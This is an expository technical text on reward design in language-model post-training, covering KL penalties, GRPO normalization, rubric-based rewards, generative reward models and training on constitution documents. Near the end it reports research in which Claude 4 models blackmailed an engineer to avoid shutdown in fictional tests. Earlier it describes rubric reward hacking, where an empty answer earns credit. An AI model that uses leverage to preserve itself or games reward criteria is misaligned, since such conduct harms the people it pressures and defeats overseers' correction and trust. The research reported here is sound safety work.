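The penalty's oldest purpose was to preserve what a model already knew, and recent research links forgetting to KL divergence. In his chapter on regularization, Lambert describes *RL's Razor*, in which Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on new tasks and measured how much worse they became at old ones. The divergence between the original and trained models, measured only on the new task, accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. A developer can therefore estimate forgetting without testing every old skill.

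Even so, the developer may not need a penalty. The same study found that reinforcement learning stays closer to the original model than training on fixed examples does, even with no KL term, because it learns from answers the model already tends to write. In another study Lambert describes, a model learned to follow directions such as "north" and was then tested on directions such as "left". Reinforcement learning raised its per-step accuracy on the new directions from 80.8 to 91.8 per cent, while training on examples reduced it to 1.3 per cent. The InstructGPT paper also showed that a much stronger penalty did not recover lost skills, though mixing in pretraining text did. This evidence supports measuring KL divergence during training more than it supports penalizing it.

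The evidence on how the penalty affects variety is less settled. Reasoning models often learn to solve each problem in fewer ways during training, and some researchers blame the penalty itself. The usual KL divergence is called mode-seeking because a model can concentrate on one kind of good answer and ignore the rest without increasing the divergence much. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) treats the type of divergence as a neglected influence on the loss of variety and tests alternatives, including the opposite direction of KL.

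However, the best policy under the usual penalty does not lose variety in this way. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by one correct method 30 per cent of the time, by another 10 per cent, and otherwise fails. Both methods earn a reward of 1, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same amount, and the best policy keeps their ratio of 3 to 1. Without a penalty, a model that always used the first method would score just as well. It is therefore fairer to call the penalty a weak protection for variety than a cause of its loss. Under the penalty, abandoning the second method adds about 0.29 nats to the KL divergence, which at β = 0.04 lowers the score by only 0.01 points.

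The opposite divergence grows without limit as the model abandons a method, but it also penalizes the model for giving up its mistakes. In principle, GRPO's k3 term already has the gradient of that divergence. But the code estimates it from the model's own answers, and if the second method's share falls to one in 10,000, only about one in 600 groups of 16 answers will include it. In nearly every batch, nothing pushes the method's probability back up. A penalty that also uses answers from the original model, as one version in *The Choice of Divergence* does, would keep supplying examples of the method after the trained model had stopped using it.

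## What remains of the defaults when checkers and rubrics supply the reward

Post-training increasingly uses signals other than human preference pairs, such as automatic checks, written lists of criteria and documents about good conduct. Most of these signals don't need a logistic curve, but nearly all still reduce an answer to one number before the model learns from it.

### Grading an answer against its group

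Rewards from an automatic checker don't need a link function, but GRPO uses another formula to turn them into advantages. It subtracts the group's average reward, which makes training less noisy without changing its goal. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, which does change the goal.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the effect for right-or-wrong rewards. If k of G answers are correct, the standard deviation is

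$$s=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

and the strength of the update is proportional to s with the division and to s² without it. In a group of eight, s is 0.33 if one answer is correct and 0.50 if four are. With the division, the problem solved once therefore counts 66 per cent as much as the evenly split one. Without the division, it counts 44 per cent as much.

When groups are large, dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards makes training maximize 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p. On that scale, an improvement from 5 to 10 per cent counts for nearly twice as much as one from 50 to 55 per cent. The formula gives extra weight to hard problems, which a developer might well want, but it gives the same extra weight to problems the model has almost mastered. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculated that the division raises the share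 of training weight on the easiest and hardest problems from 13.9 to 24.7 per cent. They also found that 44 per cent of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all incorrect, and so would contribute nothing to training.

Losing those groups introduces a separate error, which *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses. Suppose a model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time. Two-thirds of its groups of eight contain no correct answer and drop out. In the remaining groups the average success rate is about 15 per cent, so the problem looks easier than it is and a correct answer gets too little credit. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error but doesn't remove it.

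When the scores come from a reward model fitted with the logistic loss, GRPO's division by the standard deviation also discards much of the information about how strongly one answer is preferred to another. In a group of two, the higher-scoring answer gets an advantage of 1 and the other gets −1, whether their scores are 2 and 1 or 1.01 and 1. Under the logistic model, the first gap means the higher-scoring answer is preferred 73 per cent of the time, while the second means almost an even split. Larger groups preserve the relative sizes of gaps between answers to the same prompt, but not across prompts.

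*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a teaching text, introduces this kind of normalization as "a common practical trick". Researchers tested it within about a year of its spread, much sooner than anyone tested the logistic curve, and the results depend on the setting. In *Part I*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics. On easy problems, rewards soon became nearly identical, so dividing by their tiny standard deviation inflated the updates. Removing the division made training steadier on these problems but made little difference on hard ones. They got their best results by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

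Other comparisons found smaller effects. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) tried three kinds of normalization, found similar performance, and adopted the batch version as "theoretically sound and marginally better". In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model solved 52.6 per cent of school mathematics problems after standard GRPO. A version without the division, which also dropped an adjustment for length, scored 52.9 and 54.4 per cent in two runs, so the average gain was no larger than the difference between runs. Removing the division helped more in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), where it raised the measure of how faithfully a model expresses its uncertainty by 0.06 on average.

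### Scoring with a rubric

No simple program can check medical advice or an essay. A rubric replaces the program with a list of criteria for one particular prompt, and a language model judges whether an answer meets each of them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write between 7 and 20 criteria per question, working from a reference answer. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

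$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the criterion's weight. The reward no longer uses the logistic curve, but it is still a single number.

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidosis too fast is risky. The table applies the weights from their experiments to two invented answers. Answer A contains a careful calculation and a recommendation to give the full 780 at once. Answer B contains a recommendation of 150 and the reason for it, but no working.

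| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids overlooking the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | No | Yes |
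| Score | | 2.7/5.3 = 0.51 | 2.6/5.3 = 0.49 |

The risky answer wins narrowly. If these two answers made up a GRPO group, dividing by the standard deviation would turn the narrow win into the largest advantage a pair can have. A rubric at least lets the developer see the cause and change a weight, which a reward model fitted to pairs does not. The developer can also change how the scores are added up. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for models that answer questions about images, a confirmed serious fault cancels the credit from all the other criteria, so answer A would get no credit for its tidy arithmetic.

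Details of the formula can also create unintended rewards. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version in which an answer earns credit for each listed fault it avoids. If a rubric has two virtues worth 5 points each and one fault worth −5, an empty answer scores 5/15, or 0.33, for avoiding the fault.

### What rubric training achieved

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by doctors. Rubric rewards raised its score by up to 31 per cent, in relative terms, compared with rewards from a judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10.

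| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer without a rubric produced about two-thirds of the total improvement. HealthBench also grades by rubric, which suits a model trained on rubrics, but similar training on science questions raised scores on a multiple-choice test by up to 7 per cent in relative terms.

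The weights that Gunjal and colleagues set by hand contributed little. They used 1.0 for "essential" criteria, 0.7 for "important" ones, 0.3 for "optional" ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. When they removed these labels, the score rose from 37.2 to 38.8 per cent. Removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2, and keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9. The 1.6-point rise may be noise, but these results give no evidence that the chosen weights helped. Their best method overall showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for one rating instead of adding up criteria, so the judge did the weighting in a way nobody can inspect.

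None of these baselines was a reward model fitted to human preferences, but Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) included one in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. It was Skywork-Reward-V2, a public Bradley–Terry model. They trained copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same prompts and changed only the reward. Their full method averaged a rubric score, a judge's overall rating and the results of small programs that checked things like length and required words.

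| Reward | IFEval (instructions) | IFBench (instructions) | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 | 40.3 |
| Skywork reward model | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 | 44.2 |
| Rubric alone | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 | 47.2 |
| Rubric, overall rating and programs | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 | 49.9 |

Most of the rubric's lead comes from IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can verify. On writing, the reward model did slightly better than the rubric alone. The comparison isn't a test of the logistic loss, because the reward model had 8 billion parameters, while the rubric used a 35-billion-parameter judge and criteria written by GPT-5. It does show that the rubric is the better choice for precise instructions if a developer has these tools.

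Breaking a judgment into parts also lowered the judge's score. On RewardBench 2, the rubric alone scored 77.0, while the same judge scored 80.0 with one overall rating. Combining the two gave 84.7. Weng and colleagues suggest that separate criteria miss how the parts of an answer work together. They acknowledge that they did not systematically study how to weight the criteria, and combined the three scores by fixed rules.

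A model can also learn to meet the easier criteria first. In a small run in *Autorubric* (2026), results improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet.

Human preferences can still shape the reward through the rubric. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses them to train a model that writes a rubric for each research question. Agents trained with these rubrics wrote better reports than agents trained with general rubrics written by people or with rubrics written by GPT-5.

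### Reward models that explain themselves

In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking people what was wrong with a summary instead of which summary was best. Generative reward models use part of that idea. These language models write a critique of one or more answers before giving a verdict or a rating. Developers can train them by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the verdict matches the human label. This method needs preference pairs but no link function.

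That reward has a weakness, because a model that guesses between two answers is right half the time. The same kind of reward works better in mathematics, where a wrong argument rarely reaches the right answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that 20 to 30 per cent of correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, even from strong models. They therefore added a bonus for critiques that made the same main points as a person's. Suppose the person made two points and the model made three, one of which matched. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2, and their combined score (F1) is 0.4, below the threshold of 0.5, so the model gets no bonus. If two points had matched, F1 would be 0.8 and the model would get the bonus.

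Two models trained with the bonus chose the better answer more often than copies trained on verdicts alone. Written critiques are expensive, so Wang and colleagues also trained a second network to predict the bonus where no human critique existed. Training still reduces each critique to one number, though the critique may be several paragraphs long.

Generative models don't consistently beat Bradley–Terry models. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reproduces DeepSeek's results for two of its own reward models, each with 27 billion parameters.

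| Test | Bradley–Terry model | Generative model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 86.9 |
| Human votes (PPE Preference) | 68.3 | 64.7 |
| Checkable answers (PPE Correctness) | 66.7 | 59.8 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 69.0 |

The Bradley–Terry model did better on human votes, which are the data it was designed for.

The same paper proposes an ordinal model, which gives a probability to each rating from 1 to 9. The chance that answer A beats answer B is the chance that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B:

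$$P(A\succ B)=\sum_{i>j}p_A(i)\,p_B(j)$$

If answer A has a 60 per cent chance of being rated 7 and a 40 per cent chance of being rated 5, while answer B is equally likely to be rated 6 or 4, A wins with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. This follows Thurstone's idea that impressions fluctuate, but lets their distribution take any shape, much as the categorical model of Siththaranjan and colleagues does. A tie counts as a win for neither answer, so two identical answers with ratings spread evenly over the nine possible values would each beat the other 44 per cent of the time.

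One experiment compared the ordinal loss directly with the logistic (Bradley–Terry) loss, a comparison that is still uncommon. On the same 32-billion-parameter model, switching to the Bradley–Terry loss lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 per cent on every benchmark. A second experiment, on role-playing conversations, makes the ordinal loss's advantage look less certain.

| Loss, on a 7-billion-parameter model | Role-play data only | Role-play and general data |
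|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley–Terry with a margin | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Ordinal | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Ordinal, with labels of good, normal or bad | 65.4 | 70.2 |

Adding a margin to the logistic loss closed nearly all of the gap. The largest further gain came from labels that record how good an answer is, which the usual chosen-and-rejected format omits. The ordinal model averages the nine possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, into one score for training or ranking. Using the most likely rating instead lowered performance by 8.7 to 17.5 per cent, mainly because it produced many ties.

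Other new reward models keep the usual likelihood. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) build the reward from a small number of non-negative factors, aiming to make it harder to exploit. They then sum the factors for each response and apply the ordinary logistic formula to the difference between the two totals.

### Training on documents about good conduct

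A developer can also describe the conduct it wants and train the model to predict the description. Anthropic's description is *Claude’s Constitution*, a long document about the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that the document plays "a crucial role in our training process".

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with this approach at Anthropic. The experiments addressed a problem with Claude 4 models, which sometimes misbehaved as agents in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of the training data meant to make these models helpful, honest and harmless had been ordinary chats without tool use. Kutasov and colleagues had a language model write documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, few of which resembled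 the tests. They trained a base model to predict these texts, then gave it a short round of chat training. With a large, well-made set of documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

The document stage uses the ordinary next-token loss from pretraining, with no preference pairs, link function or reward. It is the only method here that drops the scalar reward as well as the logistic curve. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which brings a reward back.

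In a second set of experiments, Kutasov and colleagues first trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant faced a dilemma like those in the tests and behaved well. Misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much text. Examples in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice did equally well with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. This result depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution. Without the rewriting, misconduct was 19 per cent.

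For the first transcripts, the researchers also tried selecting examples by their scores from Anthropic's preference model. This worked even worse than selecting them with a language model instructed on what to look for. They think the preference model's scores at the time were a poor guide to proper behaviour in such situations. That is a failure of coverage, which a different link function probably would not have fixed.

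Kutasov and colleagues did not compare documents with preference training at equal effort. They present the documents as an addition and write that their methods "are not a replacement for good RL training".

### Where preference models are still in use

Anthropic was still using a preference model in May 2026, since Kutasov and colleagues refer to "the preference model (PM) we use for RLHF". They don't say how much of Claude's training depends on it. Anthropic's 2022 assistant used the logistic loss, but the company may use a different one now.

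*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds signs of rubric-like criteria in Chinese developers' technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek-V4 combines rubric-guided data with a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. GLM-5 has separate criteria for chat and role-play, including creativity, coherence and consistency over a long dialogue. The survey describes these practices as "often only partially documented", so it is unclear from the survey how much they affect training compared with reward models fitted to preference pairs.

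The effects of older preference training may also persist in the models that now grade answers. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as a grader, and OpenAI had trained its chat models on human comparisons since InstructGPT. If such a grader favours confident or well-formatted answers because labellers once did, training on its rubric scores can pass that preference to a new model without any new human comparisons.
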